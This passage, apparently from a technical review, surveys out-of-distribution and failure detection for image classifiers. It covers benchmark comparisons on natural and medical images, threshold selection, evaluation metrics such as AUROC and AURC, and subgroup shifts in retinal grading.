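Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Three used the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, respectively. A fourth, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and flags anything outside them. The other two added ReAct, a method that clips unusually large activations, to the softmax and energy monitors.

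Statistical tests compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once with OOD inputs as the target and once with the network's errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs, and the benefit of ReAct was easiest to see when the target was errors. Someone who picked a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

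Monitors usually learn what is normal from the whole training set, including images that the network misclassifies. One ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, the Outside-the-Box monitor's average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its average precision stayed at about 0.68.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). They object that OOD researchers say they want to catch a classifier's failures but test only whether a score separates two datasets. Their benchmark includes ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen sub-types of known classes (such as a new breed of ape) and entirely new classes.

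The experiments measure each score by AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted images averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a score ranks four answers from most to least trustworthy, and they are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting the top one, two, three or four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the score had ranked the wrong answer last, the average would be 0.063. A more accurate classifier also lowers AURC, so AURC depends on both how many errors the classifier makes and how well the score identifies them.

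Here are their results for two scores with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The known classes come from CIFAR-100. Lower values are better.

| Test images | AURC, softmax score | AURC, Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen sub-types of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
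| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The last three rates are high partly because every accepted image from a new class counts as an error. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of failures. They report that OOD methods did better mainly on new classes very unlike the training data. The results in the table don't fit that pattern, since the Mahalanobis score comes out ahead on CIFAR-10's classes, which resemble the training data, and behind on house numbers, which don't.

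The results also affect how far we can trust earlier comparisons. ConfidNet uses an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class. Monte Carlo dropout averages the softmax outputs of many runs with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet had looked better at separating right from wrong answers, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so it had the lower (better) AURC on CIFAR-100, 6.7% against 7.3%.

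Rounding can also make the softmax score perform worse. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds many values close to 1 to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank those images. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers was 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64. Rounding may therefore explain part of some published improvements over the softmax baseline.

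### Later comparisons

Newer work mostly supports the finding that simple confidence scores are hard to beat on familiar classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple probability-based scores were best at catching misclassifications on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For OOD inputs, the best scores depended on the network and on how far the inputs were from the training data. They also describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 21 detectors on 56 versions of one ImageNet network, in which no detector was best for every version.

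These differences are partly predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the geometry of a network's training features to shortlist detectors, without any OOD images for that network. The best detector on the shortlist performed much closer to the best one available than any single fixed choice did.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) measures how many images a system can accept while a statistical bound keeps the error rate below 5% or 10%. Confidence-based scores matched or beat two scores that also used feature distance. A combination of three signals couldn't meet the 5% target with 250 calibration images. The experiments used only clean, in-distribution images, so they don't show how the scores perform under distribution shift.

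Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, provide the main evidence on the other side. They point out that the softmax score barely responds to feature changes that do not change the classifier's confidence. Their score measures how typical an image's features are of the predicted class. It matched or improved on softmax at ranking errors in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, with the largest gains on natural shifts rather than artificial corruptions.

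This result conflicts less with the Mahalanobis score's poor results than it seems to. Shin and Kim found that the part of the features they use is close to Gaussian in some networks and far from it in others, so they estimate its distribution without assuming a shape. The Mahalanobis score assumes that features form Gaussian clusters, and this assumption may explain some of its errors. The gains were also largest where the softmax score performed worst, so a developer whose softmax score already works well should expect a smaller improvement.

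A system can also use two scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), the system accepts an answer only if the image passes one threshold for being in-distribution and another for confidence in the label. Adding the OOD score helped notably with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones.

Li, Sha and colleagues also show that a change in training can improve OOD detection while making errors harder to catch. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but its softmax score was worse at separating its errors on CIFAR-100 from its correct predictions. When they evaluated both tasks together, the ordinary network performed better.

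### Avoidable and unavoidable errors in OOD detection

A detector may miss OOD inputs because its formula uses the network's features badly, or because the features don't contain the needed information. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes with an *oracle*, a linear classifier that they trained on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images. They treat the oracle's remaining error, 1 − AUROC, as irreducible because a normal detector isn't trained on examples of the OOD images.

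The experiments used ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data and three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, made up of other classes from the larger ImageNet collection; iNaturalist, which contains plants and animals; and Textures. On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate in-distribution images from OOD ones.

Next they computed the Mahalanobis score from only the feature directions that best separated a particular OOD set from ImageNet. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer can therefore avoid much of the error only if they already have examples of the OOD inputs.

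"Irreducible" is a slightly strong word, because the oracle is linear and uses the features from one layer. A more flexible classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, might do better. The error also shrinks as networks grow, though slowly. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested, a DINOv2 model pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, so the oracle ranked the ImageNet image as more unusual in more than one in 20 random pairs.

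Ordinary scores did much worse. When Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on the three OOD sets, the average FPR@95 (here the share of OOD images accepted) was 66.5% for the softmax score and above 60% for three other uncertainty scores. Results varied widely between networks. On ImageNet-OOD, a small ResNet accepted 83% to 86% of the images, depending on the score, and the largest DINOv2 accepted 45% to 56%.

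The uncertainty scores failed systematically on some kinds of image. All of them performed at about chance on pictures of striped textures, which the networks confidently assigned to known classes. ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects received high uncertainty scores, although they are in-distribution. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

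Li and colleagues tested a modern generative model, a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, and used its error in removing added noise as the out-of-distribution score. The score detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures, because the model could often reconstruct textures accurately without having trained on them.

### Outlier exposure and its side effects

*Outlier exposure* gives the network some OOD images during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. Li and colleagues write the training loss as

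$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),y_u),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $y_u$ gives every class the same probability. The first term rewards correct labels on the in-distribution images, and the second rewards spreading the probability evenly on the outliers. The constant $\alpha$, 0.5 in their experiment, sets the weight of the second term.

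Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds each. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images. On three test sets with covariate shifts, where the correct label was still one of the known classes, accuracy fell by over 10%.

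This is probably because a network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of images also gives low confidence on some that it would otherwise have classified correctly. That is a bad trade-off for a hospital that wants its classifier to keep working after a change of scanner.

The experiment measured accuracy on all images rather than on accepted ones, so it doesn't show that more errors would get past a detector. Suppose outlier exposure raises the number of errors in 1,000 images from 200 to 300, but the detector now flags 250 of those errors instead of 100. Accepted errors then fall from 100 to 50, and the main drawback is extra work for reviewers of flagged images. The result also comes from only one small network and one set of outliers.

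How well the extra "none of these" class works also depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Vision-language models

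Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. CLIP, which most of these detectors use, can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Results are mixed on whether its broad training helps with unfamiliar images.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, for some methods, more in-distribution training images did not consistently improve CLIP's OOD detection. It hypothesizes that the extra training makes the model overconfident. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that tuning a model's text prompts for accuracy doesn't necessarily help it detect outliers. Its own method, which aims to catch misclassifications, also slightly improved OOD detection, raising the average AUROC by 0.64 percentage points.

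Corruption and new classes can also occur together. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), the softmax score of a small vision transformer had an average AUROC of 0.80 on clean images and 0.57 under severe corruption. A method that adapts during testing did better, and with CLIP it beat the best competing detector by about 12 percentage points of AUROC under corruption and 2.5 on clean images.

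*OODBench* (2026) tests vision-language models' answers instead of their OOD scores. On images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, all ten models did worse on hard OOD cases than on in-distribution ones. One model's accuracy fell from 81% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Its recall, the share of positive cases it identified, fell from 86% to 46%. CLIP and BLIP2 also made wrong predictions with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would accept those predictions.

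### Choosing a threshold

AUROC and AURC both summarise performance over many thresholds, but a working system needs a single threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tests how well developers can choose it. The study used 24 monitors and nine threats per dataset, of the same kinds as in Guérin and colleagues' experiments, and counted a monitor as successful when it flagged the model's wrong answers and accepted its right ones.

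For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of labelled images:

- in-distribution images only
- in-distribution images and examples of the threat
- in-distribution images and examples of the eight other threats
- in-distribution images and examples of all nine threats

They then tested the threshold on separate in-distribution images and separate examples of the threat. Tuning with examples of that threat alone gave the best results. Adding examples of the other eight threats made the threshold worse, and once these were in the tuning set, examples of the actual threat no longer made a significant difference. A developer who didn't know which threat to expect would, on balance, have done better to tune on in-distribution images only.

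Dang and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the scores. Mixed threats include strange-looking images that the network classifies correctly and nearly normal ones that it misclassifies, so the scores for correct and wrong answers spread out and overlap. A threshold that works well for the mixture may not work well for any single threat in it.

The criterion for choosing the threshold also mattered. In early trials, maximising the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, led to a threshold that flagged every image in 116 of 864 experiments. They then compared two alternatives: F1 after balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers, and the *g-mean*,

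$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}},$$

where specificity is the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts. Balanced F1 caught more errors, and the g-mean produced fewer false alarms. The common practice of accepting 95% of correct answers did worse than the g-mean on both combined measures, because it caught fewer errors.

These comparisons use statistical tests of rankings over 216 cases, but the cases share three datasets and six networks, so the very small p-values overstate the amount of independent evidence. The rankings also don't show how many extra errors a poor threshold would let through.

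### The experimenter's choices

In all these experiments, someone decided which images count as OOD. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats unusual renderings of ImageNet classes, such as sketches, as OOD in one test. A detector that accepts a sketch of a dog is marked wrong, even if the classifier correctly labels the sketch as a dog. *ClusterMine* (2025) cites an estimate that almost 60% of Places, a popular OOD set of scenes, overlaps in meaning with the ImageNet classes, so a detector may be right to accept some of those images.

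A network's pre-training data may also include images like the supposedly unfamiliar ones in a test set. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection, the source of ImageNet-OOD, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet-1K hardly differed. A hospital or car maker can't count on its pre-training data including the next unfamiliar input.

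The usual measures also don't account for how serious each error is. AURC counts every accepted error equally, whether the classifier has confused two breeds of dog or a truck with a bird. The g-mean gives equal weight to the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. Suppose monitor A accepts 20 errors and raises 100 false alarms, and monitor B accepts 40 errors and raises 20 false alarms. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, B is better, with a total of 60 against A's 120. If an accepted error is ten times as serious as a false alarm and is counted as ten, A is better, with 300 against B's 420.

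## Experiments on medical images

If a classifier was trained on frontal chest X-rays of certain diseases, its OOD images include a cat photograph, a chest X-ray taken from the side, and a frontal chest X-ray showing a disease that wasn't in the training data. Some of these are harder to detect as OOD than others. Medical benchmarks include different kinds of OOD images, which explains much of the difference between their results.

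### Wrong images, badly prepared images and unseen diseases

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts OOD images into three groups by how they might reach the model. Some are unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest classifier. Others show the right body part but are blurred, have poor contrast or were taken from the wrong view. The rest are properly made images of a condition missing from the training data.

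The four tests used frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, retinal photographs and slides of lymph-node tissue. In the frontal test, the classifier learned 10 of the 14 findings in a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The other four, which include enlarged heart and collapsed lung, served as the unseen conditions. The detectors could be tuned on some out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but the test used OOD images from other sources or with other conditions.

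Many detectors adequately detected unrelated and badly prepared images, except in the tissue test. No detector was significantly more accurate than guessing at detecting images of unseen conditions in either chest X-ray test. Cao and colleagues had no suitable images for testing this in tissue.

The source of the images may have made the badly prepared ones easier to detect. In the frontal test they came from a second collection, PadChest, while the images of unseen conditions came from the same NIH collection as the training images. A detector could therefore have recognised a side view partly by other differences between the collections. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the side-view test the training images and both kinds of test image came from PadChest. The badly prepared group also included children's X-rays, which may have been well prepared.

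### Shifts in 3D scans

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) studied *segmentation* networks, which outline a structure in a scan. One outlined lung nodules in chest CT scans and another tumours of the hearing nerve in brain MRI scans. The OOD scans came from different scanners, patient populations or body regions, or had artificial distortions such as noise and patient motion.

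The detection threshold in these experiments accepts 95% of in-distribution scans. The false positive rate (FPR) here is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) scans that the detector also accepts, so a random score would have an FPR of 0.95. The mean FPR was 0.59 for the best general-purpose method and 0.31 for the best method designed for segmentation.

A much simpler method, which doesn't use a neural network, did better than either, with a mean FPR of 0.25. It counts how many points in the scan have each level of brightness, compresses this histogram, and measures its distance to the nearest histogram from the training scans.

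The averages hide large differences between shifts. Here is the share of OOD scans that each of four methods accepted. SVD, the best segmentation method, compares a summary of the network's features with the nearest training scan. G-ODIN, the best general method, changes the network's output layer. Entropy measures how uncertain the network is within the region it outlines.

| OOD scans | Brightness histogram | SVD | G-ODIN | Entropy |
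|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, different scanners | 88% | 89% | 92% | 83% |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 patients | 54% | 75% | 54% | 87% |
| Liver CT | 51% | 13% | 56% | 78% |
| Head CT | 0% | 0% | 55% | 56% |
| Brain MRI, different scanners | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| Brain MRI, another type of tumour | 0% | 0% | 21% | 86% |

The best of the nine methods in the study accepted 73% of the chest CT scans from different scanners, while four methods accepted none of the MRI scans from different scanners. One likely reason is that CT brightness has a standard calibrated scale and MRI brightness doesn't, so a new MRI scanner can change the whole histogram. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method that detects a change of MRI scanner will also detect a change of CT scanner.

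Some of the apparent changes of disease were also easy to detect without recognising the disease. For example, the total volume that the network outlined was enough to detect 99% of the brain scans with another type of tumour. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that each of their OOD sets may differ from the training data in ways other than the one it is named after.

They also question their own decision to count scans of healthy brains as OOD. A segmentation network often handles such a scan correctly by outlining nothing. Flagging the scan is then a false alarm, but the benchmark counts it as a success.

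In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by defining OOD by how well the network performs. They compare the network's outline of the liver with a reference outline using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume of the overlap divided by the sum of the two volumes. A scan is OOD for a given network if its Dice coefficient is below 95%, or below 80% when too few scans reach 95%. This definition is close to what Guérin and colleagues call "out of model scope". A scan from a new scanner is therefore in-distribution if the network outlines the liver well.

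With this definition, Woodland and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance detected failures well once they had reduced the number of features. A nearest-neighbour distance did much better than the Mahalanobis distance on the unreduced features, which suggests that those features aren't Gaussian.

### OpenMIBOOD

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, built three benchmarks from 14 datasets, each around a different classifier.

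| Benchmark and task | Covariate-shifted in-distribution | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG: recognise dividing cells in tumour tissue | Images from other scanners | Other tumour types, human and canine, mostly with other changes too | Cervical and breast cell samples with different stains |
| PhaKIR: name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments, in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney surgery | Bowel polyps and cataract surgery |
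| OASIS-3: distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in brain MRI | Another type of MRI image, or another scanner | Stroke lesions, brain tumours and CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

Some earlier benchmarks group covariate-shifted images with in-distribution images, so a good detector should accept both. Gutbrod and colleagues instead test whether detectors can flag the shifted images. They argue that medical training sets are often too small for a classifier to handle such shifts, so detecting a shift can be more useful than trying to make the classifier robust to it.

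The experiments covered 24 methods that work on a trained classifier without retraining it. The methods' settings were tuned on separate images from the near-OOD datasets, so each method had some help from examples of the kind of OOD images it would face. The table gives the AUROC of five of the methods.

| Test images | Layered Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbour | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
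| MIDOG, covariate-shifted | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| MIDOG, near OOD | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| MIDOG, far OOD | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| PhaKIR, covariate-shifted | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| PhaKIR, near OOD | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| PhaKIR, far OOD | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| OASIS-3, covariate-shifted | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
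| OASIS-3, near OOD | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| OASIS-3, far OOD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The layered Mahalanobis score is the full method of Lee and colleagues, which uses in-distribution and OOD examples to learn how much weight to give each of the network's layers. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features stray in directions along which the training features vary little.

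Averaged over the three benchmarks, the layered score had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.81 for ViM. But Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. It detected dog tumours from another scanner and institution almost perfectly, but did much worse on a different human tumour type from the same scanner and institution as the training images. Its early layers respond to edges and colours, which vary with scanners and stains, so a high near-OOD AUROC may mostly reflect differences in equipment rather than disease.

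No other method scored above about 0.60 on MIDOG's scanner change. On brain MRI, ViM and the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.99 for covariate-shifted images. Half of these datasets involved a different type of MRI image rather than a different scanner, but if 0.99 is the simple average of the two AUROCs, the AUROC for the scanner change was at least about 0.97. This agrees with Vasiliuk and colleagues' finding that MRI scanner changes can be easy to detect.

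Far-OOD images weren't always easier to detect than near-OOD ones. In the surgery benchmark, ViM's AUROC fell from 0.81 on near-OOD images to 0.55 on far-OOD images. The softmax score's AUROC on far-OOD images was 0.33, meaning that when a polyp or cataract image was randomly paired with an in-distribution image, the score ranked the polyp or cataract image as more familiar about two-thirds of the time. The classifier assigned its "no instrument" label more confidently to polyp images than to images from its own training distribution.

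A classifier showed a similar problem on near-OOD images of robotic surgery. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for familiar images and 94% for unfamiliar instruments. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to accept these wrong answers more readily than the classifier's answers on familiar images. Audits have found a related problem, in which image artefacts raise a classifier's confidence.

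Smoke was difficult to detect for a different reason. It often covered only the parts of the image that didn't show an instrument, and the network had learned to recognise instruments, so its features probably contained little information about the smoke. Failing to detect smoke may not cause an error if the instrument is still visible, but the same smoke could matter a great deal to a classifier that has to recognise organs.

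Gutbrod and colleagues' FPR@95 is hard to interpret because they treat OOD images as the positive class but describe the threshold as the one that classifies 95% of in-distribution images correctly. Under either convention, a random score would give 95%. On near-OOD images, the softmax score averaged 91.7% and ViM 48.8%.

Methods ranked differently on medical images than on natural photographs. Feature-based methods generally did better on the medical benchmarks, while methods based on probabilities or logits did better on ImageNet. ViM came closest to working on both, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the medical benchmarks and 0.72 on ImageNet. In 2020, Cao and colleagues had also found that their best methods were almost the opposite of those in an earlier comparison on natural images, even though they used the same code for the methods the two comparisons shared.

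Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so their features may form tighter clusters that suit distance scores, but they leave the cause open. A hospital that chooses a detector from an ImageNet ranking would probably choose badly. A medical ranking isn't a safe substitute for a test on the hospital's own kind of image either, because the three medical benchmarks differ.

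### Stronger results on lung cancer

Two recent systems for lung cancer have reported AUROCs well above 0.9. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUECAM, which sorts microscope slides of lung tumours into two types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Its OOD set was 218 slides of normal tissue taken from beside lung tumours, and these came from the same project as the tumour slides used in training. Normal tissue could plausibly reach the system by mistake, and the classifier has no correct label for it.

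TRUECAM cuts each slide into tiles and discards those that resemble both tumour types. It constrains its network to keep different images from having nearly the same features. One OOD score uses the classifier's top probability on selected tiles, and another uses the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. With a standard image network, the probability-based score had an AUROC of 0.960 and the uncertainty-based score 0.910. With CONCH, a large network pre-trained on pathology images, the probability-based score had an AUROC of 0.854 and the uncertainty-based score 0.993.

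The classifier was trained without OOD slides, but the developers used results on the OOD slides to pick the better score for each network. The best AUROCs may therefore be slightly higher than they would be on a new kind of OOD slide.

They also measured the effect on the classifier's answers. TRUECAM uses *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one for a chosen share of patients (the *coverage*), here 95%. This guarantee assumes new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

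With equal numbers of tumour and normal slides and no OOD detection, coverage was 0.477. This is about what we should expect, since no label can be correct for a normal slide and half of 0.95 is 0.475. With the standard network, a threshold that flagged 98.0% of the normal slides also flagged 13.1% of the tumour slides. The expected coverage among accepted slides is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.869}{0.869 + 0.020} \approx 0.929,$$

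close to the 0.931 that Zhang and colleagues report. So for this mixture, the detector prevents most of the harm from normal slides.

The benefit depends heavily on how common normal slides are. If only one slide in 100 were normal, coverage by the same calculation would be 0.941 without the detector and 0.950 with it. The laboratory would still have to review 13.1% of its tumour slides. TRUECAM can also widen its label sets to make up for OOD slides that it misses, but setting the amount of widening requires calibration data with a suitable mix of OOD slides.

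In another test, the developers excluded the slides with high OOD scores from an external collection of lung tumours. The classifier was more accurate on the remaining slides, so the score helped avoid errors in this case. The developers don't know what caused the shift between the collections.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, developed a detector for a network that outlines lung tumours in CT scans. It works in four steps:

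1. The network outlines what it takes to be a tumour.
2. The software cuts out several 3D regions around the outline.
3. It extracts features of each region from five stages of the network.
4. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, estimates from the features whether the region is OOD. The software averages the estimates for the scan.

The random forest needs OOD scans for training. For the main results, the researchers trained a separate forest for each OOD dataset and tested it on different scans from the same dataset. In a harder test, they trained the forest on three of the OOD datasets and tested it on the fourth. They also tried the Mahalanobis score on the same network's features, without using OOD examples.

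The table gives the AUROC, followed by FPR@95 (here the share of OOD scans accepted).

| OOD scans | Forest trained on this dataset | Forest trained on the other three | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, blood clot in the lung | 0.958; 15.2% | 0.912; 25.7% | 0.873; 45.1% |
| Chest, patients without COVID-19 | 0.933; 25.5% | 0.910; 43.2% | 0.845; 58.5% |
| Abdomen, kidney cancer | 1.000; 0.1% | 0.998; 0.7% | 0.992; 3.1% |
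| Abdomen, healthy pancreas | 1.000; 0.0% | 1.000; 0.2% | 0.992; 2.8% |

Training with OOD examples clearly helped, even when the examples came from other datasets. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.910 still accepted 43.2% of one group of chest scans. "Unseen" is also relative here, because when the forest was tested on one chest dataset, its training data included the other.

Each condition also came from its own dataset, so the forest may have learned differences in how the scans were made as well as differences in disease. The network outlined nothing on about 10% of the OOD scans, so this detector had no region to examine in them. A developer would need a separate rule for those scans.

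Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan deliberately treat common scanner differences as in-distribution. Their network outlined tumours about equally well on scans from different manufacturers, so flagging those scans would mostly produce false alarms. A hospital that wants to know when its scanner has changed needs a detector designed to flag such differences.

### Medical vision-language models

Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested seven vision-language models. The tests covered three medical domains and eight detection methods, and included both new classes and covariate shifts such as lower image quality.

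They also proposed longer written descriptions of each class, which can mention the organ, the type of image and the appearance of the lesion as well as the disease. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, wrote the descriptions and clinicians checked them.

The richer descriptions helped in some tests, but not consistently. In their published reply to reviewers, Ju and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the models' specialised medical training, which they think makes the models worse at recognising natural photographs as unfamiliar. If they are right, developers also have to test medically trained models on obviously unrelated images (far OOD). Ju and colleagues report more consistent gains on covariate-shifted images after training on a few labelled in-distribution examples.

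### Why a high AUROC may not carry over

An AUROC measures a detector's performance on one particular set of OOD images. If those images differ from the training data in several ways, the detector can use whichever difference is easiest to detect. Kidney cancer scans, for example, differ from lung cancer scans in both the body part and the disease. A detector could separate the two perfectly without being able to recognise an unfamiliar disease in the lung.

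A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose in-distribution scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a shift raises the average score by $\delta$ without changing the spread. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the score is the average of a feature over 49 regions of the image. An image of another organ raises the feature by 4 in every region, so the average also rises by 4 and the AUROC is a nearly perfect 0.998. An unseen disease raises the feature by 4 in only one region, so the average rises by 4/49, or about 0.08, and the AUROC is 0.52, barely better than chance. Focusing on the suspicious region, as Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan do, reduces this dilution, but only if the network outlines the right region.

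A new scanner may alter every region, but only slightly. Apart from the layered Mahalanobis score, the best AUROC on MIDOG's scanner change was about 0.60, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of 0.36 in this model. With a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, a detector with that AUROC would accept about 90% of images from the new scanner. A population monitor might detect such a small change across a large batch, but it wouldn't show which images the classifier gets wrong.

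Combining several kinds of OOD image into one test can also hide a failure. Because AUROC is the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, the AUROC for a mixture is the weighted average

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mix}} = \sum_j w_j\, \text{AUROC}_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the share of OOD images of kind $j$. If 90% of the OOD images show other organs, with an AUROC of 1, and 10% show an unseen disease, with an AUROC of 0.5, the overall AUROC is 0.95. A hospital that receives no misdirected scans but does see the new disease would get a detector that performs no better than chance on its OOD images.

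## Retrospective audits: patient groups and pedestrians

A subgroup shift can raise a classifier's error rate even if no single image is unusual. Researchers can look for groups on which a classifier does worse by comparing its performance across groups in stored, labelled data.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) tested an OOD score on such a subgroup shift, using handwritten digits. The score was ODIN, a version of the softmax score that adds a temperature and slightly alters each image first. In one test, the classifier had never trained on the digit 5, so the fives were OOD inputs. With a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution digits, ODIN flagged 80% of the fives (AUROC 0.96). In the other test, the classifier had trained on all ten digits, and the new batch contained only fives. ODIN flagged 4% of them (AUROC 0.44), about the same as the 5% of ordinary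 digits flagged at that threshold, even though anyone looking at the whole batch would have noticed the change at once.

### Retinal images from seven ethnic groups

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. They trained a classifier to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels, from 0 to 4. Grades 2 and above count as "referable" disease. Sensitivity is the share of referable images that the classifier identified as referable, and specificity is the share of the other images that it identified as not referable.

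| Patients' ethnicity | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1,212 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Latin American | 18,251 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Multi-racial | 197 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| African descent | 1,979 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Asian | 1,273 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| White | 2,977 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Native American | 261 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| All | 26,150 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

Overall, the classifier missed 34 of every 100 referable images. In a clinic with only White patients, it would miss 46 of every 100 if the sensitivity in the table held there. White patients supplied 11% of the training images, so the classifier would already have been trained on images from this group.

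The lowest sensitivity, 0.50 for Native American patients, is also the least certain. The accuracy figures imply that only about 45 of their 261 images showed referable disease, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. It would be wider if it accounted for several images coming from the same patient. The gap between Indian and White patients is more certain because each group had a few hundred images showing referable disease.

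These numbers show that a classifier can perform much better for some groups than for others, even when all of the groups were in its training data. They don't describe any product, because Koch and colleagues warn that their classifier isn't fit for clinical use without recalibration.

### Testing a batch instead of an image

The same study compared three population monitors that check whether a new batch of images differs from a reference batch. Each had a 5% chance of a false alert when nothing had changed.

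- The *classifier-based test* trains a second network to tell new images from reference images, then checks whether it beats guessing on images held back from training.
- The *deep kernel test* trains a network to measure similarity in a way that makes the two batches look as different as possible.
- The third test compares the retinopathy classifier's own outputs on the two batches. It needs no training images from the new setting.

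The classifier-based test did best overall. The table gives the number of training images it needed to detect each shift in a batch of 500 test images.

| Content of the new batch | Training images | Share of trials with a detection |
|---|---|---|
| Only images too poor to interpret (OOD) | 100 | 100% |
| Only White patients | 100 | 100% |
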